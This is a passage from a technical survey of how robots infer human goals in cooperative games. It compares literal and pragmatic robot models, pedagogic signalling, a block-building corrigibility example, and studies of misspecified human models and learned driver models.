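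In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Salad needs chopped spinach, and soup must have none. On the second turn, she waits. A literal robot, which expects her to act as though it already knew the recipe, keeps making salad. A pragmatic robot infers that she would have added spinach to remove any doubt if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. Her actions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how the robot interprets them.

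They tested the method only in simulation. With four recipes and $\beta = 2.5$, the pragmatic–pedagogic pair made the right meal 70% of the time, compared with 38% for a literal pair. The literal pair reached only 71% even when the human made no mistakes. Good interpretation made up for a lot of the noise in the human's actions in this task, but finding the fixed point at every step made the method slow.

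### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid solving for a fixed point by stopping the chain of mutual expectations after four levels:

- **Level 0, the literal human.** She chooses by the Q-values she would have if she worked alone.
- **Level 1, the literal robot.** It assumes a level-0 human, updates its belief, and chooses its action by a Boltzmann rule with its own noise setting, $\beta_R$.
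- **Level 2, the pedagogic human.** She works out what the level-1 robot would believe and do after each of her actions, and chooses by the resulting expected reward.
- **Level 3, the pragmatic robot.** It assumes a level-2 human, updates its belief, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Only the level-3 robot acts. The other three exist in its calculations, and since each depends only on the level below, the robot can compute them in order. Stopping early also has some support from psychology. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) point out in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* that experiments in behavioural game theory typically find that people reason one to three steps deep.

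As a second shortcut, the method values each action as if the robot will know the human's goal from the next step on. Fern's assistant, which opened doors for students, used a similar rule. This assumption is usually too optimistic, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac look for games in which it is true.

### The limit on literal inference

Their example is a building task with two possible goals, a low shape two blocks high and an L three blocks high. The human doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces. The robot learns nothing about her goal from her first block, because both shapes start with a single block. The robot then puts a second block on top of it, which both shapes also need. Two blocks remain, and she places one before the robot places the other. The low shape needs both at the side, while the L needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

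A literal human who wants the low shape therefore has one good move, the side. If she wants the L, she has two, and since they are worth the same to her she picks one at random. Write $b$ for the robot's prior belief in the low shape. If she never makes a mistake and she places her block at the side, the literal robot's new belief is

$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

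With $b = 0.5$ this is 0.67, and with $b = 0.2$ it is 0.33. Assuming that she is more rational can't raise it, because the formula already assumes that she is flawless, and even a flawless builder who wants the L places a block at the side half the time.

The robot makes the low shape only if its belief is above one half, which requires $b$ to be above 1/3. Suppose $b$ is 0.2 and she wants the low shape. If she places a block at the side, the robot still thinks the L more likely and puts its block on top. If she puts her own block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the L and adds a block at the side. It builds the L whatever she does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term.

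The same limit appears whenever an action is a good move for more than one goal. If the true goal has $k$ equally good moves, a rival goal has $m$, and she makes a move that suits both, the literal robot's belief can reach at most

$$\frac{m\,b(\theta^\star)}{m\,b(\theta^\star) + k\,b(\theta')}.$$

The same thing happens in the kitchen, where soup has three good first moves and a sandwich has two. When she chooses bread, the robot's probability that she wants a sandwich rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. If two goals have exactly the same good moves, the literal robot learns nothing about which one she wants.

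The limit also depends on how the designer counts actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat all side placements as one action. If they had counted the four sides separately, a woman who wanted the L would choose among five good moves, four of them at the side. A side block would then be weaker evidence for the low shape, and the prior needed to get that shape built would rise from 1/3 to 4/9.

### How the pedagogic human separates the goals

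Each correct block earns the pair 1 point and each incorrect block loses them 1. Their total for the last two blocks is:

| She places | The robot places | Total if she wants the low shape | Total if she wants the L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

This example uses $b = 0.2$, the prior with which the literal robot failed, and $\beta_R = 1$. After a side block, the literal robot's belief in the low shape is 1/3, so it values another side block at $2 \times 1/3 = 0.67$ and a top block at $2 \times 2/3 = 1.33$. Under the Boltzmann rule, it places its block at the side with probability 0.34. After a top block, it is certain of the L and values the side at 2 and the top at 0, but it still mistakenly places its block on top with probability 0.12.

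The pedagogic human can now work out what each of her moves is worth:

| She wants | Value of the side | Value of the top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | $0.34 \times 2 = 0.68$ | $0.12 \times (-2) = -0.24$ |
| L | $0.66 \times 2 = 1.32$ | $0.88 \times 2 = 1.76$ |

She should place her block on top if she wants the L and at the side if she wants the low shape, since the robot then has at least some chance of adding the second side block. The literal human was indifferent between these two moves, but the pedagogic human can see that a side block would make the robot less sure that she wants the L and more likely to spoil it.

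The human now has a different best move for each goal. After seeing a side block, a pragmatic robot that expects a flawless pedagogic human can assign a probability of 1 to the low shape, and it adds the second side block. This works for any prior strictly between 0 and 1. A side block always leaves the literal robot less certain of the L than a top block does, so a human who wants the L is always safer placing a top block.

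Mistakes weaken the signal. The next table shows each robot's belief in the low shape after a side block, again starting from 0.2. The first column gives the $\beta$ each robot assumes for the human. The pedagogic human's Q-values come from the table above.

| $\beta$ | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
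| No mistakes | 0.33 | 1 |

The pragmatic robot has almost no advantage when its partner is very noisy, and an extreme prior makes it even harder to correct. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.01 in the low shape, the human's two moves differ in value by only 0.017 when she wants the L, and $\beta$ has to be about 270 before a side block raises the robot's belief even to one half. So if the human makes mistakes, the robot is corrigible only from starting beliefs that aren't too extreme, whereas Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe it as corrigible from any starting belief because one move from her can always correct it.

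### Why the modelled robot has to make mistakes

The level-1 robot's noise matters even though the robot that acts, at level 3, always takes its best action. Without the noise, the method fails in exactly the cases where the literal robot does.

Suppose the level-1 robot never makes a mistake and $b$ is 0.2. It builds the L whatever she does. If she wants the low shape, both of her moves are worth 0, and if she wants the L, both are worth 2. She has no reason to prefer either move, so the pragmatic robot learns nothing from her choice. With a small chance of error, the move that fits her goal is worth more in both cases. When $b$ is above 1/3, the method works without errors. The literal robot then adds a side block after either move. This completes the low shape if she went to the side and the L if she went on top, so her goal gives her a clear reason to choose one move over the other.

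The amount of noise in the robot's choices matters too. With $b = 0.2$ and $\beta_R = 10$, the literal robot almost never departs from building the L. A woman who wants the L then gains only 0.0025 by choosing the top, and her $\beta$ would have to be about 1,500 to make her fifty times as likely to choose the top as the side. If the level-1 robot instead acts almost at random, her choice hardly affects it, so the difference is again small. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the $\beta$ she needs grows exponentially with $\beta_R$ when $\beta_R$ is large, and in proportion to $1/\beta_R$ when it is small. They use $\beta_R = 1$ in most of their calculations.

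### Choosing one convention among several

The pair could also adopt the reverse of the convention "side means low, top means L." When the robot sees a top block, it then infers that the human wants the low shape and adds a side block, because a second top block would be worse. When it sees a side block, it infers that she wants the L and puts its own block on top, so it builds the L in both cases. Neither player can do better by changing alone, even though the pair would average 1.6 points with $b = 0.2$, compared with 2 under the better convention.

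Starting from the literal human avoids this problem. She always goes to the side for the low shape and only half the time for the L, and each later level increases this difference until it becomes a rule. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the result to a Schelling focal point, a solution that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. For example, two strangers who must meet in a city might both choose noon. Here, one convention stands out because of what someone would do alone.

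The literal human can't supply a focal point if she has no preference between the signals. If she would press the blue and red buttons at random, the literal robot learns nothing from a press and responds the same way to both buttons, so the pedagogic human has no reason to choose one over the other. The method then finds no solution, although two perfect ones exist. It needs an outside fact to start from, such as the human's slight tendency to press the blue button when her goal is blue.

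The literal meanings of words give language such a starting point. Jäger and Ebert, in *Pragmatic Rationalizability*, treat literal meaning as the default from which speakers and listeners work out their best responses to each other. Schwarz's example in *RSA vs IBR* has the same structure as the block game. A speaker knows whether all the students passed or only some. She can truthfully say "some" in either case, but "all" only if all passed. A listener who considers the two cases equally likely and assumes that she picks a true word at random will, on hearing "some", believe with probability 2/3 that not all of them passed. A speaker who anticipates this listener says "all" whenever all passed, so a listener who expects this can be certain that "some" means not all.

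Schwarz objects to versions of this theory in which the first listener must choose an interpretation, because someone who is two-thirds sure has no reason to act as if he were certain. The objection is weaker here, since a robot with a block to place does have to choose. But Schwarz prefers a listener who only holds a belief, and a speaker can change how strongly that listener believes something even when she can't change his best guess. The noisy level-1 robot shares this advantage.

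In *Regularized Conventions*, Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023) criticise level-by-level methods because the starting point can affect where the reasoning ends up. In their alternative, speakers and listeners look directly for a convention that works, but are penalised for departing from the words' default meanings. They compared several methods' predictions with people's judgements in simple games where a speaker picks out an object. The correlation was 0.74 for a purely literal listener, 0.90 after one step of best response, 0.95 for the standard probabilistic model and 0.96 for their own method. Most of the improvement came from the first step beyond literal meaning, which is encouraging for a robot that takes only a few such steps.

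*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) shows that a fixed starting policy can also help machines coordinate the first time they interact. Each agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had followed the starting policy, but plans as if the partner will follow the new policy from now on. The agents choose actions by a Boltzmann rule, and for any starting policy and any noise level above zero, the method has exactly one solution, so two agents trained separately should end up with the same conventions. Repeating the method with each new policy as the next starting policy gives higher-level policies.

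It is less clear that people's conventions grow out of literal behaviour in this way. Fukushima and Puphal compared these agents with human players of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and give each other limited hints about them. They measured how much less often a played card failed than the literal content of the hints would predict. The difference was 1.6 percentage points for level-1 agents, 21.7 for level-5 agents and 26.2 for people. In situations where both people and agents used conventions, people did no better than level-2 agents. People's advantage came mostly from hints about one card that were meant to convey something about another, which no level of agent learned to use well.

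These players' community publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers. A robot that joined them could reason upwards from literal play for a long time without discovering those conventions.

### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the pragmatic robot and the pedagogic human are an optimal pair if the game meets two conditions in the current state and belief:

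1. **Every goal has its own signal.** No action is a best move for the pedagogic human under two different goals.
2. **Signalling costs nothing.** After her signal, the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

This holds because a flawless pedagogic human always sends a signal that identifies her goal, so the robot knows the goal after one action. The second condition then guarantees that the pair earn as much reward as a fully informed pair would. No pair of policies can earn more, and since the players share one reward, neither can gain by changing only their own policy. Because one action reveals the goal, the assumption that the robot will know it from the next step on is also justified.

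The block game meets both conditions once two blocks are in place, because the pair score 2 with either goal, but not at the start, when the human's first block looks the same for both shapes. The office-supplies game fails both. The human has only three possible demonstrations for infinitely many values of $\theta$, and at $\theta = 0.49$ she gives up 0.02 by making one of each. A kitchen with four actions and five recipes fails the first condition no matter how well the players play.

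Their algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, checks the conditions while it computes the solution:

1. Find the literal human's best moves for each goal.
2. For each human action, work out the literal robot's belief and its noisy response.
3. Use those responses to calculate the pedagogic human's Q-values.
4. List her best actions for each goal. Stop if any action appears under two goals.
5. Stop if any listed action would earn the pair less than a fully informed pair would earn.
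6. Otherwise return the list. When she acts, the robot looks up the goal and plans as if it had always known it.

The running time is proportional to $|\Theta| \times |A_H| \times |A_R|$, so two shapes with two placements for each player require only eight combinations. The algorithm also requires the reward that a fully informed pair could get with each goal. Computing this is an ordinary planning problem, but it may be a large one in a long task.

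If the algorithm stops at step 4 or 5, it offers no solution. In some games, one action suits several goals, so it narrows them down without identifying one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave these games for later work. Many everyday tasks are probably like this, since people have more possible goals than distinct first moves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their approach with calculations for the two shapes, using various priors and noise settings but no human participants. They also allow the human only two placements, so she can't wait, as the cooks do, or put a block somewhere odd to get the robot's attention. A pragmatic robot may also misread someone who isn't signalling, a risk that *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) examines. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a person would still have more control over it than over a literal robot.

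### People who choose actions as signals

Studies of people helping other people suggest that the pedagogic human is a reasonable model. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments from 2016. Its model of a teacher is close to level 2, except that she cares about what the learner believes, not what the learner will do with that belief. In the first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others for showing a partner where it was. Those paid to show the goal took the more revealing route an average of 1.8 times in each set of three trials, compared with 1.05 times for those paid to reach it.

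In the second experiment, the demonstrators had to show which colours of tile were safe to walk on. They took detours across safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth between them, which would be pointless for someone who only wanted to reach the goal. A standard IRL algorithm, designed for demonstrations by people simply doing the task, learned the rewards better from these demonstrations. But the experimenters had asked for this signalling, so the results are evidence of how people signal once they decide to, not of how often they would do so unprompted.

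In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a less direct instruction, which was to place identical-looking keys on trays to help another player who didn't know which door each key opened. A literal model that places keys where they are convenient had a correlation of 0.32 with people's choices, while a pragmatic model that also accounts for what the player will infer had a correlation of 0.95. The pragmatic model has more adjustable settings, which the researchers fitted to the same choices, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

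In one layout, two trays were equally convenient and everyone chose the same one, as the pragmatic model predicts. The pedagogic human breaks the same kind of tie in the block game. In another layout, the clearer tray was slightly out of the way, and some people chose it while others chose the more convenient one. People signalled most reliably when it took no extra effort, so the theorem's second condition may matter for predicting people as well as for the proof.

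People may treat a machine differently. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) cites an experiment in which people interpreted an ambiguous message less pragmatically when they believed it came from ChatGPT, although they rated ChatGPT's abilities highly. In the paper's own study, 114 people monitored four simulated drones with help from a voice assistant. One version of the assistant left out whatever it predicted the listener already knew. For example, it said "battery low" without naming the drone. People understood these shortened alerts almost as reliably as full ones, and they caught more problems than people whose assistant gave every detail.

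The people in that study interpreted a machine's signals, whereas a pragmatic robot needs people to send signals it can interpret. The drone assistant also had an accurate model of what its listeners knew, because the experimenters had briefed them before each scene. A robot in a kitchen would have to guess what its partner expects of it, and if it guesses wrong, it will misread her signals.

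## Choosing a model when the human's behaviour is uncertain

Suppose a robot knows that people may walk on pavement and must learn whether they may also walk on grass. It sees a woman cross a park on the pavement. A literal robot assumes that if grass were allowed, she would have been equally likely to use either surface, so it raises the probability that grass is forbidden from 1/2 to 2/3. A pragmatic robot assumes that if grass were allowed, she would have walked on it to show this, so it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. That conclusion is too strong if she was only crossing the park, but the literal robot's is too weak if she was teaching.

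The example comes from the 2019 paper *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, where Milli and Dragan asked which of these mistakes is worse. Designers need to know because they often can't tell in advance whether people will teach a robot, and some users may teach while others don't.

### A ranking of the four pairs

Write $U(H, R)$ for the payoff that a human $H$ and a robot $R$ earn together. $H_L$ and $H_P$ are the literal and the pedagogic human, and $R_L$ and $R_P$ are the literal and the pragmatic robot. Milli and Dragan proved that in any game with a shared payoff

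$$U(H_P, R_P) \ge U(H_P, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_P).$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic robot is a best response to the pedagogic human, so no other robot does better with her.
2. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does, since she is the one adapting to it.
3. The literal robot is a best response to the literal human, so the pragmatic robot can't do better with her.

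This only requires the human to get at least as high a payoff with the literal robot as she would have if she had ignored it. She doesn't have to find the best way to teach. The payoff can be the reward the pair earn or the accuracy of the robot's guess about $\theta$.

Of the two mismatched pairs, a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching. The literal robot also has the better worst case. But a designer can choose only the robot, not how the person behaves, and so must compare what the pragmatic robot gains when people teach with what it loses when they don't. The ranking doesn't show how large the gain and loss are, so it can't settle the choice.

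### The ranking in the block game

The block game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac is small enough that we can quantify the ranking. We calculated the success rates below from their reward tables, and neither paper reports these rates.

As before, the woman and then the robot each place one last block, and the robot's prior probability that she wants the low shape is 0.2. Assume that 20% of people do want it and that nobody makes mistakes. Everyone who wants the low shape places their block at the side, but a literal human who wants the L also does so half the time. The literal robot builds the L whatever she does. The pragmatic robot always adds a side block, which completes the low shape if her block is at the side and the L if it is on top.

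| Robot | Human | Success when she wants the low shape | Success when she wants the L | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Pedagogic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Pragmatic | Literal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The rates follow Milli and Dragan's order. The middle two are equal because teaching is useless with a robot that builds the L regardless.

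Replacing the literal robot with the pragmatic one gains 0.2 with a teacher and loses 0.2 with a literal human. At this prior, the pragmatic robot is therefore the better choice if more than half of its users teach. For a general prior $b$ below 1/3, the share of teachers has to exceed

$$\frac{1 - 3b}{1 - b}.$$

| Prior belief in the low shape | Gain with a teacher | Loss with a literal human | Share of teachers needed |
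|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 14% |

Above 1/3 the two robots act alike, so the choice of model makes no difference. The sensible choice varies across the rows of the table, even though the ranking is the same in each.

### Control over a robot with the wrong model

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer the robustness objection by arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more to the human's actions than a literal one does, so she has more control over it even if it is wrong about her. They add that this reduces overconfidence, a known problem with the literal robot.

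The calculation supports the claim about control. A woman can get either shape from the pragmatic robot by choosing where to put her block, but she can get only the L from the literal robot. Even someone who has never thought about teaching gets the low shape from the pragmatic robot whenever she wants it.

But a person benefits from control only if she uses it. A literal human who wants the L puts her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape. She could have prevented this by putting the block on top, but she had no reason to know that. She may work it out if she uses the robot again, whereas experience would not help someone who wants the low shape from the literal robot. The argument for control is therefore stronger for a robot that people use every day than for one they use only once.

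The claim about overconfidence is false in this example. When a literal human puts her block at the side, the correct probability of the low shape is 1/3. The literal robot assigns that probability, while the pragmatic robot is certain.

The success rates also count both failures equally. With a literal human, the literal robot fails to build a wanted low shape in 20% of games, and the pragmatic robot fails to build a wanted L in 40%. If the first failure is more than twice as bad as the second, the pragmatic robot is the better choice even when nobody teaches. That could happen if the unlikely goal were urgent, such as getting the robot to stop.

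### Sixty people on coloured tiles

In the proof, each robot is a best response to the human it is designed for. Real people may not teach as a robot's designer expects, so Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on demonstrations by 60 people from the coloured-tile experiment of Ho and colleagues.

Each person crossed a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty per tile, which makes eight possible reward functions. People earned two cents a point. One group earned points only for their own moves. People in the other group knew that a second person would watch their demonstration and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive the second person's points as a bonus. Milli and Dragan gave the demonstrations to a literal and a pragmatic robot, and each robot inferred the most probable reward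 function.

The literal robot was at least as accurate as the pragmatic robot with both groups. The proof predicts this for people who were only earning points. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate with people who were trying to teach (the difference was not significant). When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic robot was more accurate, as expected, so the real teachers must have departed from the model.

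Some people in the teaching group may not have been teaching. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of that group, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the first group. In a simulation where 70% of the teachers followed the pedagogic model and the rest acted literally, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

A person can also teach with some moves and not with others. Milli and Dragan tried a model in which she chooses each action by the pedagogic policy with probability $\alpha$ and by the literal policy otherwise. An equal mixture predicted the teaching group best. Adding just 1% of either policy to the other predicted far better than the other alone, probably because each pure model assigns almost no probability to a few moves that people made.

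Neither kind of mixture explains the whole result. The mixtures lowered the pragmatic robot's performance by about ten percentage points, which would still have left it ahead of the literal robot. Real teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways, and Milli and Dragan consider these unknown differences the best reason to choose the literal robot.

The evidence comes from one task, and the people in it were teaching another person. The robots also saw only finished demonstrations, so nobody could notice a mistake and correct it. The experiment therefore can't test the argument about control.

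### Why a better predictor can be worse at inference

The pragmatic robot had the better model of the teaching group's moves, but its guesses were no more accurate. Milli and Dragan then gave it the even mixture, which predicted those moves better still, and its accuracy didn't improve. They use a small example to show how a better model of the human can fail to improve the robot's guesses.

There are two goals, three actions and nine observations. The table gives the number of times each action occurred with each goal, and the probabilities that two models assign to it:

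| Action | Times seen, goal 1 | Times seen, goal 2 | Model A, goal 1 | Model A, goal 2 | Model B, goal 1 | Model B, goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Predictive likelihood is the probability a model gives to the nine actions when the goals are known. For model A it is $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3$, four times as high as model B's $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5$. Inferential likelihood is the probability that a robot using the model gives to the nine true goals after seeing the actions. If the robot considers the goals equally likely beforehand, $x_1$ and $x_3$ identify the goal under both models, and only the three cases of $x_2$ matter. Model A gives each goal a probability of 1/2 in these cases, so its inferential likelihood is $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$. Model B gives goal 1 a probability of 1/3 and goal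 2 a probability of 2/3, so its inferential likelihood is

$$\frac{1}{3} \times \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \frac{4}{27},$$

which is higher.

Model A matches the observed frequencies perfectly but infers the goal poorly because the robot's prior is wrong. The robot considers the goals equally likely, but goal 2 occurs twice as often, and model B's mistake about $x_2$ happens to compensate for this. With a prior of 1/3 and 2/3, model A would score 4/27 and model B only 16/125. A designer who finds that a less accurate human model gives better guesses should therefore check the prior.

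One model can also predict behaviour better than another but infer the goal less accurately when the prior is right. Suppose a woman pauses 40% of the time whichever meal she wants. A model that puts this at 10%, and scales up her other actions in proportion, predicts her actions badly but still gives the correct probability for each recipe, because Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of an action's probabilities under different recipes. A model that gets the pauses right but is slightly wrong about how often she reaches for bread when she wants a sandwich could predict her actions better and infer her recipe less accurately.

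Better models do help under some conditions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, bounded the error in the inferred reward parameter $\tilde\theta$ by the error in the human model:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^\star \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

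The term on the right measures how far the assumed action probabilities $\tilde\pi$ are from the real ones $\pi^\star$, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant $c$ comes from strong log-concavity, a condition which roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Improving the model lowers this upper bound on the error, but doesn't guarantee that the error itself will fall with each improvement.

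Without the condition, the error in the inferred reward may have no useful upper bound. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, Hong and colleagues could construct a person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model but whose reward function the robot gets badly wrong. This person deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. In gridworlds and a moon-landing game, with simulated biases and some real demonstrations, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

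The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming everyone was Boltzmann-rational hurt inference much more than irrationalities the robot knew about. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further off, and the robot concludes that she values the nearby one almost as much. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a robot that is wrong about which options a person could choose from. The worst mistakes make the robot update towards the opposite of what the person wants, while others do little harm, so the paper suggests choosing assumptions that would do less harm if wrong. Milli and Dragan argue for the literal robot in the same way.

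*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that inference from any policy derived from optimal Q-values is not robust to mistakes about how the world responds to actions, so a robot that models the human by Q-values has another source of error. The result also applies to ordinary IRL, where the expert acts alone. But when the human plans around the robot, how the world responds includes what she thinks the robot will do, so the designer has to get that right as well.

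### The human's behaviour and the robot's model

In 2018 Malik and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot's model of its partner could be wrong. They used the cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes. The simulated human was either pedagogic or literal, and either flawless or Boltzmann-rational. They trained one robot for each of the four and paired every robot with every human. The table gives the share of games in which the pair made the right meal:

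| Human's actual behaviour | Robot expects a flawless teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a flawless literal human | Robot expects a noisy literal human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Noisy teacher | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Flawless literal human | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Noisy literal human | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
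| Average | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 | |

Success depends much more on the human than on the robot. Average success ranges from 0.41 to 0.94 across humans, but only from 0.66 to 0.77 across robots. A larger version with 20 kinds of human, half of them biased towards waiting, also favoured teachers.

Small differences in the table mean little. Most of the figures below 0.8 have a reported spread of 0.43 to 0.50, about what one would expect when each game either succeeds or fails. With a flawless literal human, the robot that modelled her as a flawless teacher succeeded in 74% of games, even though the robot trained for her succeeded in only 70%. No robot can beat an exact best response, so the gap must come from chance or from approximations in the planning.

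In this kitchen, the designer's assumption about noise mattered more than the assumption about teaching. The pragmatic robot did not do much worse with people who don't teach, but the table gives no strong reason to build one, since the robot that expected a flawless literal human did just as well with teachers. Only the robot that expected a noisy literal human stood out. It did best with such humans but lost about a quarter of its games with teachers, presumably because it discounted their signals as possible mistakes.

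### Learning her responses from data

A designer who trusts neither theory of the human can try to learn the human's behaviour from data. In January 2019, *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), by Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, compared this approach with modelling the human as an optimiser. The robot was a car sharing a road with a simulated human driver.

The optimiser model assumes that the driver knows the robot's plan and responds to maximise her own reward function. That function is a weighted sum of features such as making progress and avoiding collisions, and the robot infers the weights by IRL. The alternative is a neural network that predicts her actions from the recent past and the robot's plan, without assuming anything about what she wants. Neither is a fixed-policy model, since both let her behaviour depend on the robot's plan. The driver and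 the robot have separate goals, so this isn't an assistance game.

The robot started behind the woman's car and did best by nudging her out of its way. When she behaved exactly as the optimiser model assumes, the network needed about a hundred times as much data to do almost as well. It also had to keep collecting data while the robot drove. A network trained only on recorded demonstrations never learned to pass her.

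Choudhury and colleagues then changed the driver in seven ways that broke the optimiser model's assumptions. The optimiser model still outperformed the network for four of them, including a driver with blind spots. The network became better after 900 samples for a driver with different ideas about safe distances, and after 500 samples for one who planned only one step ahead. The optimiser model did much worse than the network for a driver who panicked and stopped whenever another car came close behind.

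In May 2020, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues reported a different outcome in a revised version of the paper. They had realised that the first task was too easy, because even most wrong predictions had the woman moving out of the robot's lane. In the new task, the robot starts ahead of her with two trucks blocking its way, and does best by merging in front of her so that she slows down.

Both models began with data from a woman driving alone. The optimiser model already included her wish to avoid collisions, so it predicted that she would make room, and the robot merged. The network's data had no examples of her reacting to anyone, so it was in effect a fixed-policy model, and the robot waited for her to pass. Because the robot always waited, more driving didn't produce any data on how she would respond to a merge. When Swamy and colleagues supplied data from a robot that did merge, the network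 performed as well as the optimiser model, though it needed about ten times as much data.

This time the network didn't outperform the optimiser model, even when the driver violated that model's assumptions. But this was partly luck, because the optimiser model wrongly predicted that an aggressive driver would slow down. The robot therefore merged, a move whose benefit came after the end of its short planning horizon. Swamy and colleagues still expect a network with enough data of the right kind to perform better in most tasks.

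The two versions agree that assumptions help most when data are scarce, but disagree about what happens when data are plentiful. Both used only simulated drivers. Both also called for hybrid methods, and Laidlaw and colleagues later got their best Minecraft assistants from one such hybrid, a mix of imitation and planning.

### Choosing in practice

A literal model is the safer default for a robot that doesn't know its users, especially if they don't know that it is learning. A robot with this model also benefits from teaching even though it doesn't expect any, as ordinary IRL did in the experiment by Ho and colleagues. The designer should be careful about assuming a lot of noise, because Malik and colleagues' robot, which expected noise, lost a lot of performance when people were teaching it.

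A pragmatic model is easier to justify when people know how the robot will interpret their actions, when they give up little by signalling, and when they can see a mistake and try again. If 70% of people taught in the block game, as in Milli and Dragan's teaching group, and the prior were 0.2, a pragmatic robot would build the right shape 88% of the time, against 80% for a literal one. If only 10% of people taught, the pragmatic robot would build the right shape 64% of the time.

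A learned model needs data in which the robot has tried the plans it may later use, such as merging in front of another driver.

The designer can also give the robot several models and let it work out which one fits. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, have the robot keep a joint belief over what a person wants and how she teaches, $\phi$:

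$$b'(\theta, \phi) \propto b(\theta, \phi)\, \pi_H(a_H \mid x, \theta, \phi).$$

In their example, a woman points to one short screw and the robot sorts the rest into short and long. She may choose the longest screw that still counts as short, which shows the robot almost exactly where the cutoff is, or she may pick any short screw at random. Across 100,000 simulated people, the robot with a joint belief made fewer errors than robots that assumed one strategy for everyone. Even when 90% of people used the first strategy and this robot's prior treated the two as equally common, it performed nearly as well as a robot that knew each person's strategy.

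In the block game, such a robot would learn whether a woman is pedagogic or literal from where she puts her blocks. If she wants the low shape in a fifth of her games, she puts her block at the side 20% of the time if she is pedagogic and 60% of the time if she is literal. Each block on top therefore doubles the odds that she is pedagogic, and each block at the side triples the odds that she is literal. In the long run the robot would succeed every time with pedagogic people and 80% of the time with literal people, as often as the better robot for each.

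But this depends on knowing how often she wants each shape. A teacher who wanted the low shape 60% of the time would place her blocks with the same frequencies as a literal human who wanted it 20% of the time, and the robot would mistake her for the literal human. A mixture also includes only the strategies the designer has thought of. Losey and O'Malley mostly simulated people who followed a strategy on the robot's list, which may be why their mixture helped and Milli and Dragan's didn't. Losey and O'Malley also assume that the robot's behaviour doesn't change a person's strategy, though they suggest giving old evidence less weight over time in case it does.

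A model trained on many people's behaviour can represent different types of people without anyone defining those types. Laidlaw and colleagues found that an imitation model with a memory of the game so far predicted players better than one that used only the current state. They suggest that memory lets a single model represent several kinds of player, such as more and less skilled ones.

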